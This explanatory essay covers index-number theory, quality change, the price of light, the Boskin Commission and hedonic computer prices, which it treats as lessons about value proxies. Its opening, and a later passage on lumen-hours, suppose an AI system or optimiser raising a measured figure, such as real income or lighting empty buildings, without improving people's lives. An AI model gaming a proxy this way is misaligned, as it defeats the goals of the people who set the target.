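# What quality change and index-number problems teach about measures of value under radical change

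## How statisticians compare two different economies

Economists measure wealth, output and living standards with index numbers. An index number is a single figure that summarises how many prices or quantities changed between two situations. These are usually consecutive years in one country, so most products on sale are the same, most prices have moved by a few percent, and tastes have barely changed. But people also link these figures into series that span generations, and use them to compare societies that sell almost none of the same products.

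Real income is a value proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, in this case how well they can live. A proxy matters more when an optimiser acts on it, meaning any agent or process (a firm, a planner, a training algorithm, an AI system) that picks actions because they raise a given number. Suppose a government instructs a very capable system to make the country wealthier. Thirty years later, real income is a thousand times its old level, in an economy that sells hardly anything the old one sold. The system may have raised the figure without improving how well people can live. This is the problem described by Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target. Even if the system had been perfectly honest, it would still be unclear whether "a thousand times" means anything definite.

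The oldest way to compare two dates is to price the same basket of goods at both. In 1707 William Fleetwood, the Bishop of Ely, wanted to compare how far money went for an Oxford student in his own day and in 1460, so he priced five quarters of wheat, four hogsheads of beer and six yards of cloth. The legislature of Massachusetts did something similar in 1780 for soldiers whose pay had been eroded by inflation, using a basket of corn, beef, wool and sole leather. *The Early History of Price Index Research* (Diewert 1988) describes both cases but calls Joseph Lowe, who worked the method out in detail in 1823, the father of the consumer price index. Lowe knew that baskets go out of date and proposed to renew his every five years. He thought this safe because "any alteration of that kind must be so gradual", and the method has relied on that assumption ever since.

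### Splitting a change in spending

Modern theory starts from total spending. Write p for the price of a product and q for its quantity, with a raised 0 for the earlier situation and a raised 1 for the later one. Total spending V is then Σpq, price times quantity added up over all products. Diewert (2021), in *Basic Index Number Theory*, sets the task as one of splitting the change in spending into two factors:

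V¹ / V⁰ = P × Q

The change in money spending, expressed as a ratio, equals a price index (P) multiplied by a quantity index (Q), so choosing a formula for one index determines the other. National accountants normally choose P and divide the spending ratio by it to get "real" growth. A price index used this way is called a deflator. Every measure of real output therefore depends on how statisticians choose to average prices.

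Laspeyres proposed comparing prices using the earlier basket of goods in 1871, and Paasche proposed using the later one in 1874. The economist Oulton (2017) lists their indexes among the four formulas most used in practice. The other two are compromises. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. The Törnqvist index multiplies together the price ratios of all products, each raised to the power of the average of that product's shares of total spending in the two situations.

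| Formula | Price index | Quantity index of the same name |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp¹q⁰ / Σp⁰q⁰ | Σp⁰q¹ / Σp⁰q⁰ |
| Paasche | Σp¹q¹ / Σp⁰q¹ | Σp¹q¹ / Σp¹q⁰ |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) |
| Törnqvist | Π(p¹/p⁰)ˢ | Π(q¹/q⁰)ˢ |

Dividing spending growth by a Laspeyres price index gives a Paasche quantity index, and vice versa. Statistical offices long preferred the Laspeyres formula for consumer prices, largely because it requires only old spending shares and current prices, while the Paasche formula also requires current quantities. Diewert calls the two "equally plausible" and adds that they generally give different answers.

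### Food and computers

Suppose an economy has two products, food and computers. The price of computers falls from 10 to 1, and the number people buy rises from 5 to 50. Food costs 1 per unit throughout, and people buy 50 units both before and after the change. Total spending is 100 in both periods, split equally between the two products.

At the old prices, output rises from 50 + 50 = 100 to 50 + 500 = 550, so the economy has grown 5.5-fold. At the new prices, output rises from 50 + 5 = 55 to 100, so it has grown 1.82-fold. The Fisher index gives √(5.5 × 1.82), or 3.16. The three figures differ only because a computer is worth ten units of food at the old prices and one unit at the new.

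Suppose instead that the price of computers falls a millionfold, from 10 to 0.00001, while spending on them stays at 50. People now buy five million computers. Measured at the old prices, output has grown about 500,000-fold. Measured at the new prices, it has only doubled, and it could never more than double however far computer prices fell, because the old economy's food alone would still cost 50, half the value of current output. The Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of these two measures, shows growth of about 1,000-fold.

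More generally, if the computer price falls by a factor of k and spending on each product stays at 50, output grows by a factor of (1 + k)/2 at old prices, 2k/(1 + k) at new prices and √k by the Fisher index.

| Computer price falls by a factor of | Growth at old prices | Growth at new prices | Fisher | Old-price answer ÷ new-price answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.050 | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.002 |
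| 2 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.125 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 3.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

The ratio in the last column equals 1 + (k − 1)²/4k. When k is close to 1, the second term is about (k − 1)²/4, which is negligible, so in an ordinary year the choice of formula matters only to specialists. When k is large, the second term is roughly k/4, so the disagreement between formulas grows in proportion to the price fall.

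Index formulas give different growth figures when relative prices change and buyers shift towards whatever has become cheap. If an economy simply made ten times as much of everything, every formula in use would show tenfold growth. Diewert treats this negative correlation between price changes and quantity changes as the normal case. One would expect rapid technical progress to produce it, because such progress makes some things nearly free and leaves the prices of others about the same. The problem became serious for American statisticians when computers entered the national accounts.

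### What a correct answer would be

Edgeworth complained in 1888 that there are "as many kinds of average as there are purposes". In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs defined an index for one purpose, measuring the cost of living. His index is the ratio of what a household must spend to reach the same level of satisfaction at two sets of prices, C(u, p¹) / C(u, p⁰). The expenditure function C(u, p) is the least amount of money that buys satisfaction level u at prices p.

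Nobody can observe satisfaction, but the definition of a cost-of-living index still limits the values it can take, as Diewert (2021) shows in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*. A household with enough money to buy its old basket at the new prices can live at least as well as before, and it may be able to do so with less money by switching to goods that have become cheaper. The Laspeyres price index, which tracks the cost of the old basket, is therefore an upper bound on the cost-of-living index at the old standard of living. Similar reasoning about the new basket shows that the Paasche price index is a lower bound on the cost-of-living index at the new standard.

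These limits apply to two different numbers, and each number is bounded on only one side. Konüs proved that for some standard of living between the old and the new, the index does fall between Laspeyres and Paasche. Diewert concludes that an average of the two should approximate a true index well if they are "not too far apart". The two price indexes are 0.55 and 0.18 in the tenfold example, and 0.5 and 0.000002 in the millionfold example.

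The same example shows why the standard of living matters to a cost-of-living index. When computer prices fall tenfold, a household so poor that it spends everything on food gains nothing, and its index is 1. For a household that spends nearly everything on computers, the index falls close to 0.1. The two households face the same prices and may have the same tastes but different incomes.

Economists remove this dependence by assuming homothetic preferences, under which richer people buy the same mix of goods as poorer people, only more of each. The expenditure function then factors into C(u, p) = u × c(p), where c(p) is the cost of one unit of satisfaction. The u cancels out of Konüs's ratio, leaving c(p¹)/c(p⁰), a single index for every standard of living. The Laspeyres index is an upper bound on this index, and the Paasche index is a lower bound. Dividing spending growth by this single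 index gives the growth in satisfaction, on a scale where doubling the quantity of every good doubles satisfaction.

A national figure needs two further assumptions. First, households must share the same tastes. Otherwise each group has its own cost-of-living index, and the average depends on how each group's spending is weighted. Second, tastes must not change, because the index compares the cost of reaching one level of satisfaction at two dates, and that level has to mean the same thing at both. If tastes are homothetic, shared and unchanging, the index has one value whatever reference level is chosen. Diewert acknowledges that consumers' tastes are not homothetic, because demand for every product would then have to rise in exact proportion to income, and the evidence contradicts that.

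Even together, the three assumptions do not determine the size of the gain. In the millionfold example, for any figure between 2 and 500,000, there are homothetic tastes under which a household would buy exactly these two baskets and count its gain as that figure. Statisticians cannot tell which of these tastes a household has from two observations of prices and purchases. If people always split their spending evenly between food and computers, their satisfaction is proportional to the square root of the quantity of food times the quantity of computers, so the gain is 1,000 and the Fisher index is exactly right.

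The Fisher index is right for a wider family of tastes than that, and the family is flexible enough to approximate any smooth homothetic tastes near a given point. Diewert calls an index with this property superlative. The Törnqvist index is also superlative, and Diewert reports that such indexes track one another so closely around a point of equal prices and quantities that it generally "will not matter too much" which one a statistician picks. That result applies only near such a point. In the food-and-computers example, the two formulas agree even for a millionfold price change, but only because spending stays evenly split. If people instead came to spend just 10 of their 100 on the almost free computers and 90 on food, growth would be about 447-fold using the Fisher index and about 63-fold using a Törnqvist deflator.

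### Chaining, and the products that do not match

Statisticians usually measure a large change in small steps. A chained index compares each year only with the year before, updates the weights at every step, and multiplies the links together. In the example, chaining greatly narrows the gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche quantity indexes. When the millionfold price fall is divided into a hundred equal proportional steps, with spending evenly split throughout, the chained indexes are about 1,270 and 790, compared with 500,000 and 2 in the direct comparison. Diewert found the same narrowing in Canadian consumption data for 1947 to 1971.

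The improvement depends on prices and quantities moving steadily in one direction. When they swing back and forth, chaining can itself introduce an error, known as chain drift. In *The Pure Theory of Money*, Keynes (1930) imagined a war that disrupts prices and consumption, after which both return exactly to where they were. He was fairly sure that the chained index would not return to its starting value, a problem economists call path dependence. Diewert wrote in 1988 that the comparison of methods led to "no clear choice", but he still favored chained Fisher indexes. He has since grown warier, and in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (2025) he still treats chain drift as an open problem.

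A second open problem on his list is the lack of matching. All the formulas above need a price and a quantity for every product in both situations, but some products disappear and others arrive with no earlier price. Henry Sidgwick noted in 1883 that goods improve in quality and that trade brings in "entirely new kinds of things". He thought the only solution was to compare amounts of satisfaction directly, which he admitted was a looser procedure. Alfred Marshall proposed chaining in 1887 to deal with the same problem. He observed that a new product nearly always appears first at a scarcity price, and that its later fall in price can enter the index year by year. Diewert points out that this captures only some of the benefit, because the index leaves out the product in the period when it first goes on sale.

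Price indexes can adjust for some quality changes easily. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002), an expert panel's review of American price statistics, gives the example of a petrol that gives every car 25 percent more miles per gallon and is otherwise the same. If the product is redefined as miles of driving, its price has fallen by 20 percent. This method works whenever the new product is equivalent to a larger quantity of the old one. It fails when a product has characteristics that nothing had before. The panel doubted that any practical technique could help in such cases, or even that radically different goods belong in a discussion of prices.

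Hausman (2003), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index*, thought the panel had its priorities wrong. He argued that ignoring substitution towards cheaper goods causes a second-order error, a small part of the consumer's gain, and cited an estimate of 0.3 percent a year for it. Ignoring new goods and better quality causes first-order errors, because the index misses the gain itself. This ranking is persuasive for a statistical office's year-to-year work, but it relies on a Taylor expansion and so assumes that price changes are not enormous. The squared term in the food-and-computers example is a second-order effect of this type, and with a millionfold change it makes the two answers differ by a factor of 250,000.

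### Three ways for a measure to fail

These troubles do not share a cure, and it helps to sort them by what would put them right.

Sometimes the problem is bad data, as in Hausman's example of discount stores. When a product from a department store drops out of the American price sample and the same product from Wal-Mart replaces it, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the index, treats the two as different goods and does not count the lower price as a price cut. The Bureau's defence is that cheaper shops give poorer service. Hausman replies that customers would not have moved to Wal-Mart in such numbers if they were indifferent between the two. This question has a right answer, and checkout records of what people buy and where would do much to settle it.

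A formula can stop fitting even when the data are accurate. In the millionfold example, every price and quantity is exact, and more of the same data would not narrow the range from 2 to 500,000, but knowing people's tastes would. If an economist could estimate how much food people would give up for the thousandth computer and for the millionth, they could identify the figure in the range that is correct for those people. That figure exists even though it may be very hard to estimate, especially for prices that nobody has yet faced.

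The last possibility is that the quantity no longer exists to be measured. Keynes came close to saying this of real output in general. In *The Choice of Units*, a chapter of his *General Theory*, Keynes (1936) called a community's output a "non-homogeneous complex" that nobody can strictly measure except in special cases, such as when all its items grow in the same proportion. He compared saying that net output is higher than ten years ago to saying that Queen Victoria was a better queen but not a happier woman than Queen Elizabeth. He thought such remarks had some meaning, and he accepted rough statistical comparisons, within limits, for historical purposes, but he refused to base exact analysis on them. An optimiser told to maximise real output does base exact analysis on them, since it must rank every pair of possible futures, including futures that differ greatly from each other.

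Whether a formula has failed or there is no quantity to measure depends on tastes. Under Konüs's definition, a comparison has an answer as long as a single set of preferences ranks both situations, even if one includes products the household has never seen. Keynes's hardest example has no such shared set of preferences. He wrote in 1930 that there is no hope of finding a rate of exchange between gladiators and cinemas. A Roman crowd and a modern audience might each be able to rank the two by their own tastes, but a statistician with perfect records of both societies would still have to decide whose ranking to use.

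## The price of light since 1800

Oil lamps, tallow candles and fluorescent bulbs all give off visible light, which physicists measure in lumens. A burning candle gives about 13 lumens, so in an hour it produces 13 lumen-hours. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the Yale economist William Nordhaus used lumen-hours to calculate how the price of light had changed, and compared the result with what ordinary price statistics would have recorded. Light is an unusually clean case of quality change because the same unit applies to every lighting technology, however different the devices are.

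### What sixty hours of work would buy

Nordhaus needed to know how much light each fuel and lamp produced, and he measured some of the oldest himself. Tim Harford describes the experiments in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the firelight with a light meter. He then filled a Roman lamp with sesame oil and found that an eggcupful burned all day, and more brightly than the wood. According to HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, an open fire gives 0.00235 lumens per watt, while a compact fluorescent bulb gives about 68.

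The price of a lumen-hour is the money or working time needed to obtain a unit of fuel, divided by the lumen-hours that unit yields. The table uses Harford's figures for the light that sixty hours of work would provide, expressed as how long one modern bulb would take to give the same light.

| Source of light | Time with one modern bulb |
|---|---|
| Wood fire | 54 minutes |
| Tallow candles, eighteenth century | about 10 hours |
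| Carbon-filament bulb, 1900 | 10 days |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | over 5 months |
| Electric bulb, 1990 | 10 years |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, early 1990s | 52 years |

Between the top and bottom rows, the working time needed to buy a given amount of light fell by a factor of about 500,000. To test price statistics, Nordhaus used money prices over a shorter period, 1800 to 1992. He compared a conventional index, built from the prices of the things people bought to make light, with the price of a lumen-hour. The conventional index rose three- to fivefold, as The Economist's *The trouble with GDP* (2016) reports, while the price of a lumen-hour fell more than a hundredfold. Nordhaus concluded that the conventional index had overstated the growth in price by a factor of 900 to 1,600, according to City A.M.'s *A ray of light in these dark days*. Together, these figures imply that the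 money price of a lumen-hour fell roughly 300-fold.

Spread over the 192 years from 1800 to 1992, this error comes to between 3.6 and 3.9 percent a year. At 3.6 percent, an error doubles about every twenty years, so over the whole period it doubles nearly ten times and reaches a factor of about 900.

### Where the error enters

Suppose gas lamps give 1,000 lumen-hours for 10 cents, and then electric bulbs arrive that give the same light for 4 cents. Statisticians track the price of gas until most households have changed to electricity, then track the price of electricity. They join the two series so that the index stays level at the moment of the switch, a procedure called linking. Later, a better filament doubles the light from each unit of electricity, while the price of electricity rises 20 percent.

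The index is now 20 percent higher than it was under gas lighting, but the price of 1,000 lumen-hours has fallen 76 percent, from 10 cents to 2.4 cents. The index is therefore five times too high. It left out a 2.5-fold fall in the price of light when electricity replaced gas, and a twofold fall when the new filament replaced the old one.

The index may track the price of gas or electricity accurately between switches, but it misses the saving from switching, because neither product's own price reflects it. Collecting prices more often or updating the weights every year would not remove this error. Linking gives the right answer only if the old and new products offer equal value for money at the time of the switch, and old and new lamps did not.

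The remedy is to measure the price of light itself. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* explains how Fouquet and Pearson did this in a separate series for Britain. They combined the price of each energy source, the cost of the lamp, and how efficiently the lamp turned energy into light. They then averaged across candles, gas and other sources, weighting each by its share of the light people used.

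### From light to wages

An error in the price of light alone has little effect on a general price index. Jeff Tsao and his coworkers at Sandia estimate that the world has spent about 0.72 percent of its output on light for three centuries, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014). People bought more light about as fast as it became cheaper. At that constant share, even a 1,600-fold error in the price of light puts the general index off by only about 5 percent over 192 years. The error was alarming because price indexes might have similar errors for much else that people buy.

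To see how much that would matter, Nordhaus sorted consumption by how far technology had transformed it. He classed sectors as run-of-the-mill, "seismically active" or tectonically shifting, with lighting in the last group, and assumed larger errors for sectors that had changed more. His estimates of the bias across all consumption ranged from 0.5 to 1.4 percent a year. In the official data, real wages grew by a factor of 13 to 18 between 1800 and 1992. Correcting for the low estimate raises that factor to about 40, and correcting for the high one raises it to about 190.

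Charles Hulten, who discussed the paper at the conference, found the high figure implausible. Gordon (2005), in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, expressed his objection in terms of potatoes. If the high figure is right, the median household in 1800 lived on $143 a year at 1992 prices, enough to buy 1.3 pounds of potatoes a day and nothing else. If the same bias extended back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died, a household could have bought only 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day, yet the burghers in Bruegel's paintings look well fed.

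This is a good argument against projecting a bias of 1.4 percent back through the centuries, but a weaker one against the high figure for 1800 to 1992, because some of the absurdity comes from using one price index for everybody. A poor household in 1800 spent much of its money on food, and most of Nordhaus's correction comes from other things.

Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in their *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, imagine someone with a thousand dollars to spend from either the first Sears mail-order catalogue, of 1893, or the last, of 1993. Official indexes show prices rising more than tenfold between those dates. But Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that most people would want to spend their first two or three hundred dollars at 1893 prices, on goods such as steak at 50 cents a pound, and their last few hundred on video recorders and other modern inventions.

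To resolve the paradox, Gordon argued that the official index must have *understated* inflation for some necessities, and he found evidence in women's dresses. Between 1914 and 1993, the official price index for clothing rose by a factor of 7.6, while the price of the median dress in the Sears catalogue rose by a factor of 32.7. The pictures and specifications suggest that the older dresses were, if anything, better made. Sellers tended to raise prices when they introduced new styles, and a matched-model index misses those increases because it follows only identical dresses. Gordon also used regression to build an index that adjusted for the dresses' characteristics, and it rose much faster than a matched-model index from the same catalogues. Linking can therefore err in either direction, depending on whether new models are better or worse value than the old ones.

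Light is also an extreme case. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, chose nails because an ancient Roman would recognise a modern one. Relative to overall consumer prices, nails became about 10 times cheaper between the late 1700s and the mid-twentieth century, while light became about 3,400 times cheaper between 1800 and 1992.

Even for nails, it is unclear which unit to price. Wire nails, which replaced cut nails around 1890, cost more per pound and gripped the wood less firmly, but each one weighed less. More recently nails have become more expensive again, though nail guns have offset part of the increase if the price includes installation.

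### The Boskin Commission

In 1995 the US Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission of five economists, chaired by Michael Boskin of Stanford and including Gordon, to estimate the bias in the consumer price index. The government used the index to raise pensions and adjust tax brackets, and the commission calculated that the bias would therefore add $1.07 trillion to the national debt between 1997 and 2008.

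The Boskin Commission's report, published in December 1996, concluded that the US consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Quality change and new products accounted for 0.6 points. Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, describes how the members reached that figure with no budget for new research. They divided the index into 27 categories and looked for existing evidence on each. Where there was none, they sometimes extrapolated from related goods, for example from computers and television sets to electronic toys. They assigned no bias to eight categories and the largest bias, 5.6 percent a year, to appliances and electronics.

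They mostly counted only the error from adding wholly new products to the index late, and did not try to estimate the full value of those products to buyers. Mobile phones, for instance, entered the index a decade or more after they reached the market, when their price had already fallen by 80 percent or more.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics replied that the Commission had paid too little attention to products that got worse and had generalised too freely from a few studies. It also objected that its staff could not make such estimates routinely for a monthly index. It added that it already made large adjustments for quality, which two of its economists, Brent Moulton and Karin Moses, put at 1.76 points a year. According to The New York Review of Books, some economists thought this adjustment was so large that the Bureau might be overcorrecting.

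Gordon answered that 1.65 of the 1.76 points came from linking, the procedure that fails for lamps and dresses. When a shop stops selling an item and the Bureau links in a replacement, it treats the whole price difference as a difference in quality, although nobody has judged the quality of either item. Leaving out the most extreme pairs reduced the total adjustment to 0.3 points. This is a strong reply to the claim that the Bureau had already dealt with quality. The charge of guesswork is harder to dismiss, though Gordon fairly observed that assuming a bias of exactly zero is also a guess.

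The Bureau nevertheless changed its methods considerably. In 1999 it adopted an averaging formula that allows for substitution between similar items, which lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year. It began updating its spending weights every two years, after using the previous set for eleven. It also started using regression on product characteristics to adjust the prices of computers and television sets.

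Ten years after the report, Gordon revised the Commission's figures and estimated how much bias remained.

| Source of bias (points a year) | Commission, for 1995–96 | Gordon's revision, for 1995–96 | Gordon, for 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution between goods | 0.40 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.4 |
| Cheaper shops | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Quality and new products | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1.10 | 1.2–1.3 | 0.8 |

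He lowered the figure for quality because of his work on clothing and rents, and raised the figure for substitution because a new chained index had grown 0.38 points a year more slowly than the ordinary one. He thought the remaining bias was at least 1.0 after allowing for new products and longer lives.

Other estimates are close to his. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, put the bias at about 0.85 points a year, and an earlier review by Lebow and Rudd put it at about 0.9. These reviews draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. Mark Bils, working from the Bureau's own price records, found a quality bias of 2 points a year for durable goods, about double what the Commission had assumed for them. Even at 0.85 points a year, the error compounds to a factor of two in about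 eighty years.

### Services that nobody can meter

Statisticians can keep a price index meaningful through a complete change of technology if they base it on a service that people want both before and after the change and that can be counted. Light meets this condition better than almost anything else people buy, but the price of a lumen-hour still leaves out some gains. As Bresnahan and Gordon point out, electric light also saved people the time they had spent trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and it let them use their evenings. On the other hand, charging all the wood in a fire to light makes early light look more expensive than it was, because the fire also cooked food and kept people warm.

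Bresnahan and Gordon add that as light became cheap, people put the extra lumens to less and less valuable uses. Buyers stop when more light is no longer worth its price. That limit would not apply to an optimiser rewarded for producing lumen-hours, which could raise its score by lighting empty buildings all night.

A unit is much harder to find in medicine. The Bureau used to price hospital inputs such as a day on the ward, which is like pricing lamp oil instead of light. If a new operation lets patients go home the same afternoon, treatment can become cheaper even while the price of a day in hospital rises. The Bureau switched to pricing the treatment of particular diseases in its producer price index in 1992 and in its consumer price index in 1997. In the four years after the first switch, hospital prices rose 2.0 to 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly in the producer index than in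 the consumer index.

But treatments also get better at keeping people alive. In research that Gordon reviews, David Cutler and two colleagues found that the old method overstated the growth in the price of heart attack treatment by 2.0 percent a year. When they included the value of patients' longer lives, the overstatement rose to between 3.1 and 3.5 percent. The higher figures depend on the money value they put on extra years of life, which can't be found by physical measurement.

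## Computers in United States GDP

Computers are harder to measure than light and easier than medical care. Engineers can state a machine's speed and memory exactly, but buyers care about both, and no single unit like the lumen-hour combines them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, avoided the problem until December 1985 by keeping its price index for computers fixed at 100, as Landefeld and Grimm explain in *A Note on the Impact of Hedonics and Computers on Real GDP* (2000). A million dollars' worth of computers in 1985 therefore counted as the same quantity of computing as a million dollars' worth twenty years earlier.

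### Pricing characteristics instead of machines

The index that replaced this assumption came from regression, a statistical procedure that finds the equation that best predicts one quantity from several others. A statistician collects the prices and characteristics of many models sold in two different years, then fits an equation such as

log(price) = a + b × speed + c × memory + d × D + error

D is 0 for models sold in the first year and 1 for models sold in the second. Because the equation uses the logarithm of price, b is roughly the percentage by which one more unit of speed raises the price of a machine with a given memory, and c does the same for memory. The period effect, d, is the part of the price difference between the two years that speed and memory cannot explain. Statisticians read it as the change in price at constant quality and call an index built this way a hedonic index.

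Suppose that in the first year a machine with a speed of 10 costs $1,000 and one with a speed of 20 costs $2,000. In the second year a machine with a speed of 20 costs $1,200 and one with a speed of 30 costs $2,400. All four have the same memory. The average price has risen 20 percent, from $1,500 to $1,800. But in both years ten more units of speed double the price, and at any given speed the price has fallen 40 percent. The regression measures this fall as d = −0.51, the natural logarithm of 0.6. The equation also implies that the slowest machine, which is no longer on sale in the second year, would have cost $600 that year.

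Griliches (1961), in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Automobiles*, showed that the method was practical. He collected list prices for between 50 and 103 models of four-door sedan in each of nine years between 1937 and 1960, and predicted them from horsepower, weight, length and features such as automatic transmission. The improvements of the 1950s explained the entire rise in car prices over the decade when he valued them at their implicit prices in 1950, but only a little over half of it when he used 1960 prices. The results differed because cars had become much more powerful while the implicit price of horsepower had dropped. Laspeyres and Paasche indexes disagree in the same way, though here the disagreement is within a single product. Hedonic regression can supply missing prices, but the researcher still has to choose which year's weights to use.

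In *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity* (1991), Griliches traced the hedonic method to a 1928 thesis on vegetable prices and to Andrew Court's 1939 work on cars, which used the word "hedonic". He also recalled fierce opposition from critics who said that it could not be done, that it should not be done, or that statistical offices were already doing it by linking. He thought their strongest objection was that the analyst must use a lot of judgement, for instance in choosing the characteristics. He answered that the standard procedures also rely on judgement, but less visibly.

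In December 1985, BEA adopted a hedonic index for computers that it had developed with IBM. It later extended the index back to 1959. By the late 1990s, the index for computers and related equipment was falling by about 24 percent a year, fast enough to bring prices below a fifteenth of their starting level in a decade.

Some economists suspected that the regressions were producing this fall. Landefeld and Grimm answered with a comparison by Aizcorbe, Corrado and Doms, who followed identical models of desktop computer from quarter to quarter between 1994 and 1998. Their matched-model index fell 30.6 percent a year and their hedonic index 31.0 percent. But in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, Pakes (2003) found that hedonic indexes fell 15 to 19 percent a year in his data for 1995 to 1999, while matched-model indexes hardly moved.

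The estimates probably differ because the researchers compared prices at different intervals. When a faster chip arrives, shops mark down older machines before they stop selling them, and a quarterly index includes those markdowns. Pakes compared prices a year apart, by which time about 84 percent of the models had disappeared. Models that disappear tend to be those that newer machines have made obsolete, so an average over the remaining models leaves out the biggest price falls. Both studies found that computers became much cheaper at constant quality, but the size of the fall differs considerably. Over four years, a fall of 17 percent a year roughly halves the price, while 31 percent a year cuts it by more than three-quarters.

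### What the coefficients mean

*Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) explains why the coefficient on speed is not the value that people place on speed. Each buyer faces the market's schedule of prices and characteristics, and picks the machine at which one more unit of speed costs exactly what it is worth to them. A film studio therefore picks a faster machine than a typist does. Each manufacturer likewise picks the design at which extra speed brings in exactly what it costs to add.

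The price schedule touches each buyer's valuation and each manufacturer's costs at only one point. A regression recovers the schedule, but Rosen concluded that the schedule's slopes "reveal little about underlying supply and demand functions". They give the value of slightly more speed to a person who has already chosen how much to buy, but not the value of the whole machine to that person or what the typist would pay for the studio's computer.

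Rosen assumed perfect competition. Where a few firms sell distinctive products, prices also include profit margins, which change whenever a rival introduces something new. Pakes found that his coefficients changed from year to year, markedly so in 1998, when Intel's Pentium II chip became dominant. In some years, one of the two speed terms had a negative coefficient. He did not think this mattered for a price index, which requires good predictions of price but not stable coefficients.

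Griliches was also modest about what his numbers mean. He asked what the market would charge, and left aside whether buyers were right to pay it. Suppose clothes with one union label sell for 5 percent more than unlabelled ones, and clothes with three labels for 15 percent more. The regression will predict that clothes with two labels sell for 10 percent more, even if laboratory tests find no difference between the clothes.

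He also allowed characteristics that nobody wants for their own sake, such as a car's weight, as long as they vary with something people do want, such as its size. That works while manufacturers design cars for drivers. But a manufacturer rewarded for lowering the hedonic price index could lower it by adding ballast, which makes a car heavier without making it larger.

Still, a hedonic index can give a lower bound on the welfare gain from a fall in price, by the same reasoning that makes the Laspeyres price index an upper bound on the cost-of-living index. If a household bought the slowest machine for $1,000 in the first year and could later buy an equally good one for the predicted $600, it gains at least $400.

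Pakes generalises this argument. The hedonic index puts an upper bound on the compensation that consumers need after a change in prices, and so a lower bound on their gain when prices fall. The argument requires the old product, or something at least as good, to remain available at the predicted price. He warns that the true gain may be far from the bound, because the index leaves out whatever buyers would have been willing to pay above the market price for a faster or portable machine. In the example, the gain could be $450 or $4,000 with the same price data.

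### Features that older models lacked

Most statistical offices run a separate regression for each period, according to *New Characteristics and Hedonic Price Index Numbers* (Crawford and Neary, 2019). This gives an implicit price for every characteristic in every period, and the offices put those prices into an ordinary index formula. They do not use the single pooled regression described above because each new batch of data would change the results for earlier years.

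The formula uses the ratio of each characteristic's later price to its earlier one. If no model had an airbag in the earlier period, airbags have no earlier price, so the ratio can't be calculated. The usual response is to leave the feature out of the comparison, so the index omits what buyers gained when the feature first became available.

Mobile phones show how much this can matter. Crawford and Neary describe how manufacturers competed to improve their phones' cameras, from a fraction of a megapixel at the start of the 2000s to five megapixels in Nokia's N95 in 2007. The first iPhone then came out with a two-megapixel camera and no flash, autofocus or video, which made it worse on the characteristics that manufacturers had been competing over.

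One study measured the size of the problem using British data on 36 car models from 1988 to mid-1995. Air conditioning, powered seats and drivers' airbags entered the data in the last quarter of 1993.

| Method | Rise in new car prices, 1988–95 |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for quality | 47–49% |
| Ordinary hedonic indexes | 23–32% |
| Hedonic index with an allowance for new features | about 8% |

To get the last figure, Crawford and Neary had to assume a particular shape for buyers' tastes, in which one number, σ, describes how readily people substitute one characteristic for another. They multiply the ordinary index by

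(η¹ / η⁰)^(1/(σ − 1))

where η is the share of spending that goes on characteristics available in both periods. If new features account for a tenth of later spending and no old ones have disappeared, η falls from 1 to 0.9. With their estimate of 1.61 for σ, the index comes out 16 percent lower. Moving σ up or down by one standard error, 0.20, changes that to 12 or 23 percent, and with a σ of 3 it would be only 5 percent.

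The pooled regression is a useful check because it can include new features and value them at their market prices. It gave a figure near the top of the ordinary hedonic range, so most of the further drop to 8 percent probably reflects the gain that buyers are assumed to get beyond the price they pay. Such gains are surely real, but their size here depends heavily on σ and on the assumed shape of tastes. Griliches conceded that the hedonic method could not deal with a really new product, one "whose uses and dimensions had no precedent".

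### Economic growth in 1998

The new computer prices soon caused problems elsewhere in the national accounts. To calculate real GDP, BEA deflated spending on each type of product separately to value quantities at the prices of a chosen base year. Until 1996, it then added up these values. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) uses this method to calculate US economic growth in 1998 with four different base years.

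| Prices used | Growth of real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

All four figures describe the same output in the same year. Whelan estimates that computer output was growing by about 60 percent a year in this period, and the rest of GDP by 3.2 percent. For the total to grow by 37.4 percent, computers must have made up roughly 60 percent of the economy when valued at 1970 prices, though they made up about 1 percent of actual spending. As in the food-and-computers example, growth looks faster when measured at older prices, a pattern known as the Gerschenkron effect.

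Whelan asked why anyone should care what output would have been worth at an earlier year's prices. The computers Americans bought in 1998 would have been worth an enormous amount at old prices, but Americans would not have bought so many at those prices.

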